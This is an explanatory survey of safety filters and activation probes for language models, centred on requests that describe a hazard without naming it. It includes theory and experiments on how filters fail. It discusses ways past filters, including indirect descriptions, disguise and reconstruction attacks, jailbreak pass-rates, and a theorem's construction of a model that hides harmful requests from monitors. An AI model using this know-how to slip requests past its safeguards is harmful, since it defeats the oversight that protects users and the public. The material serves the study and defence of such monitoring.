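# Text filters and activation probes for requests that describe a hazard without naming it

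## What it means to describe a hazard without naming it, and how filters read a request

A safety filter is a program that checks requests to a language model, or the model's replies, and flags material that the developer does not want the model to handle. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is unreliable, so deployed systems usually add filters. Filters come in two kinds. A text filter uses only the words of the request, the reply, or both. A probe uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes those words. People sometimes call text filters "surface-level" and probes "representation-level".

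Probes began as research tools and have recently gone into practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to the probes now guarding Google's Gemini models against requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which a probe screens every conversation.

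Text filters and activation probes both face requests that describe a dangerous agent, a target or a person without naming it. It is still partly open whether probes handle these requests better than text filters do, because most experiments vary something closely related rather than whether the request uses the name.

### Names and descriptions

Indirect reference means picking out a person or thing by description, role or relation instead of by name. Suppose a school doesn't want its chatbot to write this term's essay on Plato, so it puts "Plato" on a list of blocked words. A pupil types "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*", and the chatbot writes it because the request contains no word on the list.

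Philosophers call a phrase of the form "the F" a definite description, and they have argued about such phrases since Bertrand Russell published a paper on them in 1905. On Russell's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) sets out, "the F is G" makes three claims at once: something is F, at most one thing is F, and whatever is F is G. In symbols:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx)

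Put "wrote *The Republic*" for F and the formula contains no symbol for Plato. It contains a condition, and Plato happens to meet it.

Russell (1918) observed in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* that anyone who knows English understands "the author of *Waverley*" on first hearing, because the words in it fix its meaning. Knowing that the phrase describes Walter Scott also requires knowing that Scott wrote the book. Similarly, people used the names "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" without connecting them until astronomers discovered that both are Venus. A request that describes a hazard usually leaves out the fact that links the description to the hazard, so a filter could process every word correctly and still not connect the description to the thing on its list.

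Adding *The Republic* to the list wouldn't help the school much, because every fact that singles somebody out yields another description, and nobody can list them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the ways people pick out Aristotle: the teacher of Alexander the Great, the leading influence on Aquinas, the pupil of Plato who wrote the *Metaphysics*. The last of those phrases would also set off the school's filter, since it contains "Plato", although the essay would be about Aristotle.

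A request to a chatbot doesn't have to meet Russell's standard that a description fit exactly one thing. Russell pointed out that "the inhabitant of London" fails it because London has many inhabitants. A pupil who asks for an essay on "that Greek with the cave" has not strictly identified one person either, but the chatbot will probably still write about Plato.

### Describing, softening and disguising

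Studies of filters often fail to distinguish three largely unrelated changes to a request. The pupil can describe Plato without naming him, soften the request's aim, or disguise its text.

| Version of the request | Names Plato? | States the aim plainly? | Ordinary text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write my essay on Plato." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*." | No | Yes | Yes |
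| "I wonder what an essay on Plato might look like." | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first sentence in a letter-for-letter cipher | Only once decoded | Only once decoded | No |

Softening a request makes its aim less explicit. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) defines explicitness as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim, independent of what the person is requesting. A request can be blunt without naming Plato, or name Plato and hardly ask for anything. In practice, softening a request and leaving out the name tend to occur together, because someone who rewrites a request to sound milder may well drop the name too. An experiment on explicitness is therefore relevant to indirect reference, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the missing name.

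Disguise changes the text itself, and Cunningham and colleagues report two classes of attack that do this. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material for the model to put together. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to alter the form of its reply, for instance by using harmless words in place of sensitive names.

A stand-in looks a lot like a description, but it refers to something by agreement, while a description refers by fact. "The person who wrote *Waverley*" refers to Walter Scott because he wrote the novel, and speakers can't change that by agreement. If two people agree that "the gardener" means Plato, they have made a new name for him, and a filter needs the part of the conversation where they agreed on it. To interpret a description, a filter needs only general knowledge. Riddles, which Cunningham and colleagues group with stand-ins, are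 a borderline case because their clues are descriptions.

### One request, five filters

Now send "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*" through each type of filter.

A keyword filter fires when a listed word, name or pattern appears. If Plato's name is on the list, the filter still misses a request for an essay that describes him without naming him. It would do better on the reply, because an essay on Plato will almost certainly name him. Describing a subject in the request does not by itself keep its name out of the answer.

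An input classifier judges only the request. Today it is usually a text guard, a language model trained or instructed to label text safe or unsafe. An influential example is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), built from a model with 7 billion parameters. The guard receives a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as its score. Because the categories are supplied as text, the school could add "essays about Plato" to the list. Whether the guard then flags the pupil's request depends on whether it has learned who wrote *The Republic* and whether that knowledge affects its verdict.

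How a filter reads a request also depends on its training examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes generating synthetic requests and replies from a written "constitution" of harmless and harmful categories, then varying their style and language. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The team produced some of these by listing keywords for each category and telling a model to work them into prompts, which gives variety but puts a listed term into every prompt made that way. The team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same shape, so that the guard would not learn to treat an innocent verb as a warning sign. The two prompts in the pair that the report prints differ only in the hazard's name. Training on such pairs seems a good way to teach a guard to ignore the verb, but also to rely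 on the name.

An output classifier judges only the reply. The finished essay contains plenty of evidence that its subject is Plato. But if the pupil had asked only when the author of *The Republic* was born, and the chatbot had answered "Around 428 BC", nothing in the reply would point to Plato.

An exchange classifier assesses the reply together with the request, so its input includes both the date and the question. By this definition, Llama Guard's reply check was already an exchange classifier, because the conversation it receives includes the user's message. Cunningham and colleagues built a version that first assesses the request, then reassesses the exchange in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the reply grows. They adopted it after disguise attacks got past separate input and output classifiers, and it resisted attacks better in their tests.

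A probe takes as input the activations of the chatbot's own model as it processes the pupil's request, rather than the text itself. The model passes the text's tokens through a stack of layers, and the activations are the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The case for using probes on indirect reference depends on whether the model has, by some layer, linked the author of *The Republic* to Plato, and whether the resulting activations resemble those for the plain name. If both are true, a probe that learned from plain requests could also flag the described one.

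### The arithmetic of a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted small classifiers, called probes, to the layers of image-recognition networks to measure how easily each layer's numbers could be sorted into the right categories. They compared the probes, which don't affect the network's training, to thermometers.

The basic linear probe computes

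p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and flags the request if p exceeds a threshold τ. Here x is a vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ squashes that sum, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a probe reads three activations, x = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, adding b gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The probe flags the request if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9. Real activation vectors hold thousands of numbers, and a request has many tokens. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages w · x over all the tokens. The Anthropic probe produces a score at every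 token, so it can raise a flag partway through a reply. More elaborate designs give some tokens more weight than others.

To train a probe, Kramár and colleagues run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations from one layer near the middle, and adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln p for each harmful prompt and −ln(1 − p) for each harmless one. The penalty for the toy request above is 0.44 if it was harmful and 1.04 if it was not. The language model does not change. The minimisation problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note for their own linear probes, so training cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

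Some researchers compute what they call a harm direction without fitting a probe, by subtracting the average activations of harmless requests from those of harmful ones. They score a request by how far its activations lie along that direction.

A probe can still rely on vocabulary, because it learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those that could lead to substantial real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The first training examples they generated with GPT-4o relied too heavily on particular words. They changed the procedure and used a classifier that only counts words to filter out examples whose labels could be predicted from such words.

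### What "surface-level" does and doesn't mean

The label "surface-level" describes what a filter receives, not how deeply the filter processes it. A keyword filter's processing is shallow too, but a text guard is a language model with its own layers and activations.

Some text filters are structurally similar to probes. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which checks a reply token by token, gets its verdict from small classifiers attached to the guard's last layer. McKenzie and colleagues built the fine-tuned text filters in their comparison in a similar way, by replacing a language model's final word-predicting layer with a linear classifier and training the whole model. Karne also extracted a harm direction from inside Qwen3Guard by the same method he used on the model it was guarding. The main difference is that a text guard requires running a second model to compute its own activations,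 while a probe uses those of the protected model.

Borrowing does not give the probe more information about the request. Alain and Bengio argue this from the data processing inequality, which says that if Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then Z can carry no more information about X than Y does. So no layer holds anything about the input that the layer before it lacked, but later layers hold the information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image as raw computer code, where only the photograph would warn a person on the savannah in time.

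The pupil's request doesn't include the fact that Plato wrote *The Republic*, though. That comes from what a model learned in training, and the guard and the protected model each have their own weights. Qwen3Guard's sizes run from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the models that such guards protect are often much larger. The difference hardly matters for a famous book, but the larger model is more likely to have the relevant fact for an obscure description. This seems the most solid reason to expect an advantage for probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers find internal representations much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be true, but it needs testing, and it doesn't follow just from a probe's use of activations.

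### Recall, false positives and rare events

Every filter here scores a request and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines the filter's recall, which is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Researchers often compare filters by AUROC instead, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter with a high AUROC can still be useless. For example, a filter that scores every harmful request above exactly 95% of harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.95, but if its threshold is set so that only 1% of harmless requests are flagged, it catches no harmful requests.

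Real filters and probes catch many high-stakes conversations but also miss many. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets they used for development. On the test datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model filter caught 55%.

A filter's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests it is tested on. Karne sets each filter's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process, are a harder test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and that a threshold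 set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and that a filter with 90% recall flags 90 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a 0.05% rate with the same recall, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one flag in seven is correct.

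Cunningham and colleagues ran their system silently on a month of Claude traffic and report that it would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Harmful requests are so rare that the two rates must be close, but the first includes any correct refusals. Rates this low are also hard to measure on a small sample, because 0.05% of 10,000 harmless prompts is only five prompts.

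If each false flag means a refusal, 10,000 in a million will annoy a lot of users. If it only triggers a second check, it just takes some extra computing. This is the reasoning behind a cascade, in which a filter that needs little computing screens everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that needs more. In the Anthropic system, exchanges that score above a threshold on the probe go to a text guard. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so the probe alone clears low scores and flags high ones, while a language model classifies the cases in between. In either design, a harmful request that scores low on the probe never reaches the second filter.

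## What theory says about filters that see only text

### Finite lists

The simplest argument against keyword filters is that a list is finite and the possible descriptions of a thing are not. New descriptions can even appear after the list is finished. Suppose a school writes a list on Sunday to block references to Plato. If the librarian moves a bust of Plato to the window on Monday, "the philosopher by the window" now describes him, but it isn't on the list. The school could block "the philosopher", but that would also block questions about "the philosopher Kant". A filter can recognise the new phrase only if it has the information that Plato's bust is by the window.

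The chatbot needs that fact too. If it has no information about the bust, it can't write the essay, and the description doesn't help the pupil. A description defeats a filter only when the chatbot can connect it to Plato and the filter can't. This gap in knowledge is very large for a keyword filter, while for a text guard it consists of whatever the chatbot's model has learned and the guard hasn't.

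A simple program can enforce a ban on a finite list of phrases without a single error, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. But the school wants a rule about Plato and has written one about the word "Plato". Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call a rule about strings syntactic and a rule about meaning semantic. They also describe a list that would give a guarantee, which is a list of everything the system allows. A chatbot that accepts only fifty approved questions will never write the essay, but it also can't answer any other question.

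### Rules about meaning

Text filters are meant to enforce rules about what text means, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can do this perfectly. Their first argument is about programs, which chatbots often write. It relies on Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do).

Suppose a school bans programs that ever print "Plato", and a filter can always tell whether a program breaks this rule. One could then take any program, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints "Plato". The new program would break the rule exactly when the original finishes, so the filter could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

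Amer and colleagues generalize this. If a model can output every possible string, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. One direction is immediate, because an error-free filter would be such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings.

The theorem is less serious than it sounds, because it gives no lower limit on a filter's average error and doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice. It's also hard to see how an ordinary description would cause the problem. Somebody could ask for an essay on "the philosopher who is Plato if this program finishes and Aristotle if it doesn't", but in general neither the filter nor the chatbot could work out which philosopher that is.

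A low average error is still not enough against somebody who goes looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

expected loss per request ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an output does. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one request in 20,000 ends in harm, however well the filter handles everyone else's requests.

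The second argument in *LLM Censorship* applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible recoding to its reply, that the reader may know how to undo it, and that a recoded forbidden text still counts as forbidden. A reversible recoding can then turn any group of forbidden texts into an equally large group of innocent ones. A filter that receives only the reply can't rule out that the model used such a recoding, so it has to allow everything or block everything.

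This result applies to disguised requests, though, where a recoding works because the filter lacks a private key. A description relies instead on facts that anybody can look up, such as who wrote *The Republic*. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the result covers only output filters and would not apply to a filter that reads both the request and the reply, as an exchange classifier does. They did not consider methods based on a model's internal representations, and they expected guarantees for those to be hard to establish.

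The first argument also applies to probes. A model computes its activations from the text, so the model and probe together are a program that takes in text and returns a verdict, and the theorem about error-free filters covers every such program. Any theoretical advantage of probes must come from how much computing a filter can use.

### Filters that are faster than the model

A limit on length makes an error-free filter possible in principle, but that filter might take far too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what filters can do with limited computation. The paper's prompt filter can learn from data and from querying the model during training, but once deployed it has no access to the model's weights or internal workings. It must also let ordinary prompts through with high probability, because otherwise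 a filter that blocked everything would succeed.

In their main theorem, an efficient filter is one that runs much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. A lot depends on ε, and the theorem doesn't give its value. Suppose that t is a trillion and that a guard a hundredth of the model's size takes ten billion steps. If ε is 0.5, then t^ε is only a million and the theorem doesn't reach this guard. If ε is 0.9, t^ε is about 63 billion and the guard may well be covered. (This is only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as the numbers grow and not at any particular size.)

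The theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. It states that there exist a second source of prompts and a language model such that

- prompts from the second source make that model produce harmful outputs,
- the model almost always behaves normally on the harmless prompts, and
- no efficient filter can distinguish the two sources.

"Distinguish" has an exact meaning here. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every filter within the time limit flags prompts from both at almost the same rate:

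| Pr(flag, given a harmful prompt) − Pr(flag, given a harmless prompt) | ≤ δ

where δ shrinks towards zero as the cryptography gets stronger. The sources can still differ, and a slower filter might find the difference. The first probability is the filter's recall and the second is its false-positive rate. So a filter that flags 1% of the harmless prompts catches only about 1% of these harmful ones, and its AUROC is about 0.5.

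The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. They are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have long experience with the best-known candidate, which dates from 1996, and believe it is secure, but nobody has proved that it has no shortcut. In the proof, the harmful request is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

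Ball and colleagues also prove other versions that cover stronger filters but require further conditions. Theorists usually formalize "feasible" as "polynomial-time", meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

| Filter checks | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
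|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | The model solves hidden puzzles |
| Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | One-way functions | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model |
| Prompt and reply | Any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | The filter can't compute the measure of harm |

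The last row gives the result on output filters. For every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's replies are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies. The measure represents the eventual effects of a reply in the world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Harm is easier to recognise in an essay on Plato, and they grant that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the reply.

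Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to the output theorem's proof. The second model puts a hidden message in its reply, which the measure of harm can decode but the filter cannot. They argue that such a system already violates their requirement that a system behave as specified when nobody is attacking it. The objection seems fair. The theorem shows that undetectable harm is possible under some definition of harm, but the proof uses a definition made to fit the hidden message.

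In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a defence that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of blocking them cannot combine three properties: changing similar prompts in similar ways, preserving the model's usefulness, and making every output safe. Their result leaves open whether better training or a different architecture would work.

### From the theorems to ordinary descriptions

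In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that, according to the theorem on prompt filters, every honest model has a malicious replacement that defeats the filter. They point out that it doesn't follow that an attacker can defeat the filter around a particular honestly trained model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the work more broadly than the theorem supports, as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology.

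Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. Their example is the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case led to the theft of over 60 million dollars. The published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds a second defence. An outside body that can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for any model, so a single model that defeats the filter is enough to refute it. This is a good argument about regulators, but it has much less force for a developer that trained its own model and has no reason to think the model solves puzzles hidden in prompts.

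The published version also reports a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards. Llama Guard 2, a later, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's guard, let 34% of them through. ShieldGemma, a guard with 2 billion parameters, let through 79%. These results show that two small guards miss many jailbreaks, but not that every guard must. The experiment also didn't compare prompts that name a thing with prompts that describe it, so it didn't test indirect reference.

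The theorem is hard to apply here mainly because it concerns time, while recognizing a description mostly requires knowledge. In the proof, the filter fails because it can't finish a long computation. To flag "the author of *The Republic*", a filter needs one fact. It can use that fact quickly if it learned it in training, and otherwise running for longer is unlikely to help. The theorem therefore offers only a loose analogy, which is that a filter with fewer resources than the model will probably be unable to do some things the model can. That's plausible for obscure descriptions, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

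### Judgment inside the model, or a guard to match it

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so a developer can't make a powerful model safe just by putting weaker filters around it. In the 2026 version, they say that filtering requires about as much computing as the model uses, and access to the model's architecture and weights.

Probes seem to fit this conclusion. A probe does little computing itself, but it starts from the results of the model's computing, so the time limit in the main theorem doesn't apply to it. A probe could still fail where an outside filter does, because the activations could contain the request in a form that a linear probe can't separate from harmless requests. Someone building a malicious model like the one in the proof could presumably arrange this deliberately. For ordinary models, experiments suggest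 that activations sometimes link a description to the thing described, but the theorems neither predict this nor depend on it. Amer and colleagues treat probes as a source of evidence about particular systems, not a general guarantee.

An obvious alternative to putting the judgment inside the model is to use a text guard as capable as the model. The main theorem doesn't rule this out, although Marinov and Fitzgerald note that prompts designed to fool such a guard might still succeed. Villa and colleagues propose pairing a model that writes answers with a filter of similar complexity that accepts or rejects them. They prove that if each part meets its own requirements, the combination meets both sets. The main difficulty is building a filter that meets its requirements.

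Ball and colleagues anticipated this reply and have two objections. If the filter were as powerful as the untrusted model, one could use the filter and drop the model. Somebody would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Both problems are serious for anyone who distrusts the model, but they matter less to the school, which trusts its chatbot well enough and is worried about its pupils. The school could use a second copy of the same model as the guard, with instructions to judge requests instead of answering them. The copy would have learned the same facts as the chatbot, including who wrote *The Republic*, though it might not always apply them when judging a request. The school would have to pay for a second large model to process every request, and avoiding that cost is a probe's clearest advantage over this arrangement.

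## Whether a model's activations contain a thing that was only described

A probe trained on requests that name their subject can catch a described subject only if the model's activations link the description to the subject and resemble the activations for its name. Researchers have tested the link, and to some extent the resemblance, with harmless facts about singers, countries and everyday objects.

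### Two-hop questions

"The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" is an example from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, correctly completes it with "Athens", so "Plato" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. A person would get there in two steps, or hops, from the book to its author and from the author to his birthplace. In the usual notation, the question combines two facts:

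(e₁, r₁, e₂) = (*The Republic*, author, Plato)
(e₂, r₂, e₃) = (Plato, birthplace, Athens)

Plato is the middle entity, which researchers call the bridge entity.

Suppose a model is asked where the man who wrote *The Republic* was born. Only the step from the description to Plato matters for filtering, because that step identifies what the request is about. The question about his birthplace just prompts the model to take that step. A correct answer doesn't prove that it did, because the model could have learned to link *The Republic* directly to Athens from texts that mention both. Researchers read the activations to find out whether the model identified Plato.

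### Projecting activations onto the vocabulary

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its last layer's activations by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same calculation to the activations of an earlier layer. If "Plato" gets an unusually high probability, those activations presumably contain information about Plato.

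Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used this to score how strongly a layer points to the middle entity:

score = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), taken at the first token of the entity's name

Here x is the layer's activation vector at the last token of the description, LayerNorm rescales it, W is the matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The last token is the natural choice because this kind of model processes text from left to right, so no earlier token's activations can reflect the whole description.

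They then compared pairs of prompts. One prompt asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and the other for the mother of the singer of "Thriller". Stevie Wonder sang only the first, so if the model identifies the singer, the score for "Stevie" should be higher in the "Superstition" prompt. Across 45,595 prompts, the right description raised the score in 71% of pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 78% for the 70-billion version, each at its best layer, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate varied widely with the type of description, and was between 92% and 100% when the prompt described a country by its national anthem and asked for its president.

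These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a pair counts as a success if the score rises at all, even if the probability of "Stevie" only goes from one in a million to two in a million. So 78% is not the share of prompts in which somebody could have read the singer's name off the activations.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes is a method that inserts an activation vector from one prompt into another and lets the model put it into words. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and saved the activations at the last token of "Imagine", one vector per layer. They then ran a second prompt that introduces Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". They replaced the activations for "x" at some layer with one of the saved vectors and let the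 model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the middle entity, here the performer, as found.

The table excludes prompts that the model could answer with either the song's title or the words "performer of" removed. It covers cases where the model answered the whole question correctly and also named the performer when asked directly.

| Model | Layers | Found at end of description | Average first layer | Found at end of prompt | Average first layer |
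|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 15.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 34% | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 37% | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 46% | 35.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 66% | 12.2 |

When the middle entity appears, it is usually at the last word of the description, within about the first third of the layers. It reaches the end of the prompt later, between a third and halfway through the layers.

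In a quarter to a half of these cases, Biran and colleagues never found the entity at the end of the description, although a single hit would have been enough. They tried every combination of source and target layer and sampled three continuations for each, which makes about 3,000 attempts per prompt in a 32-layer model. The decoder probably caused some of the misses, because when they looked for the final answer at the end of the prompt, they found it in only 71% to 86% of cases, even though the model went on to give that answer.

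Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong although it had both facts. The middle entity still appeared in 41% to 78% of these, generally at a later layer. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected the answer in 32% to 66% of them, for at least one choice of layers. They conclude that the model sometimes identifies the middle entity too late to use it. A probe attached to one fixed layer could similarly miss a described hazard if the model identifies it only at a later layer.

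### Countries and years

A model might still answer from loose associations that those checks didn't catch. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which many web pages mention alongside her for other reasons. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They put the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 models and told the models to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

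GPT-4o answered only 7.6% of the questions for which it had both facts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. On an otherwise similar set of questions without these precautions, the average rate across models was about three times as high. But the low totals mostly reflect the mix of questions, since in about 96% of them the middle entity was a year:

| Middle entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
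| A country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| A year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

Patchscopes gave a matching result on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, where descriptions of countries produced the middle entity more often than descriptions of years did.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these percentages are out of date. The gap between countries and years is more likely to still matter, because it means that an average rate across all descriptions is a poor guide to any particular kind of thing. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because facts about countries appeared together, or already combined, more often in the training data. If that's right, models should resolve descriptions of much-discussed things more reliably than descriptions of obscure ones. The results for singers and Olympic years don't show how reliably models would resolve a description of a dangerous agent.

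### Adapters that decode unnamed entities

Patchscopes inserts an activation vector into a place where the model normally processes something else, and small changes in the vector's size can produce fluent nonsense. Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter to translate the vector first, and left the model itself unchanged. The simplest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b

where h is the activation vector, α is a single number that scales it, and b is a vector that shifts it. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, that makes 4,097 numbers to learn. They trained one such adapter on nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. For each topic they took the activations for "Tell me about" followed by its title, subtracted the average over all topics, and trained the adapter so that the model would describe the topic when given the result.

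They tested it on two-hop questions, including the one about *The Republic*. They kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered immediately and whose middle entity it could name when asked (12% of the original set), and sampled 500 of them. They then decoded the activations at every layer and token, ten times each. The middle entity appeared at least once for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without the trained adapter. It can't appear before the word that identifies it, so in the question about *The Republic*, the model has nothing that points to Plato until it reaches "Republic".

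The 91% figure counts a question as solved if even one of thousands of readings contains the right name. Among questions that both the trained and untrained adapters solved at least once, only 4.26% of the trained adapter's readings named the entity, compared with 0.38% of the untrained adapter's. The experiment also doesn't show how often the readings would name Plato when the prompt had nothing to do with him, which is the most important figure for a filter.

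Pepper and colleagues compared the adapter with linear probes that they trained to identify entities, one for each layer. The best single probe found the middle entity in 67.0% of questions, and the adapter found it in 73.0% at its best layer. With all layers and tokens pooled, the probes found it in 85.6% and the adapter in 91.0%. This is more encouraging for filters, because it shows that a linear probe can recover much of the information. But these probes learned to recognise entities in general, while a hazard probe learns only to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

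Another newer decoder, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into written explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on models trained to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and give hints about it. On four base models, 14% to 27% of the explanations named the right word, and at most 2% named a word that belonged to one of the other models. The right word was already readable while the model processed the question, before it wrote any hint. The wrong-word rate provides a rough check on false alarms, which the two-hop tests lack. But the models had learned these words in training, so they did not have to infer them from a description.

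### Descriptions compared with names

Two-hop questions embed a description in a larger question. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) instead tested plain descriptions of 200 everyday objects on three small models. Each prompt described an object without naming it and ended with "This object is called". The study then compared the activations at that point with those for the object's name and for ten other names of similar length and familiarity.

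The measure was reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right name is the closest match, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Chance would give about 0.27. At the best layer, the average was 0.73 to 0.76 for the smallest model and 0.87 to 0.91 for the other two. The evidence was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 40% to 75% of the way up. So by the middle layers, a description produced activations that resembled those for the name.

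Other methods gave different results on the same activations. Patchscopes stayed close to chance, and vocabulary projection stayed near chance through most of the middle layers and improved only later. Failure to decode a name is therefore weak evidence that the activations don't contain it. The information may also be coarse. In one of the models, three-quarters of the way through the layers, activations from the description of a closely related object raised the probability of the right name almost as much as activations from the right description. A probe that detects only the general category might catch a described hazard but also flag harmless things in the same category.

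The study also covered objects that a model failed to name even though it could pick the right description from four options. The activations for these objects were about as similar to the right name as those for comparable objects that the model did name, though there were only 15 to 34 pairs per model, and traces of the name were weaker on another measure. A probe might therefore detect something that the model fails to name. The main reservation is that Cárdenas Piepereit read the activations exactly where the prompt asks for the name, whereas a pupil who wants an essay doesn't ask the chatbot to name the author first.

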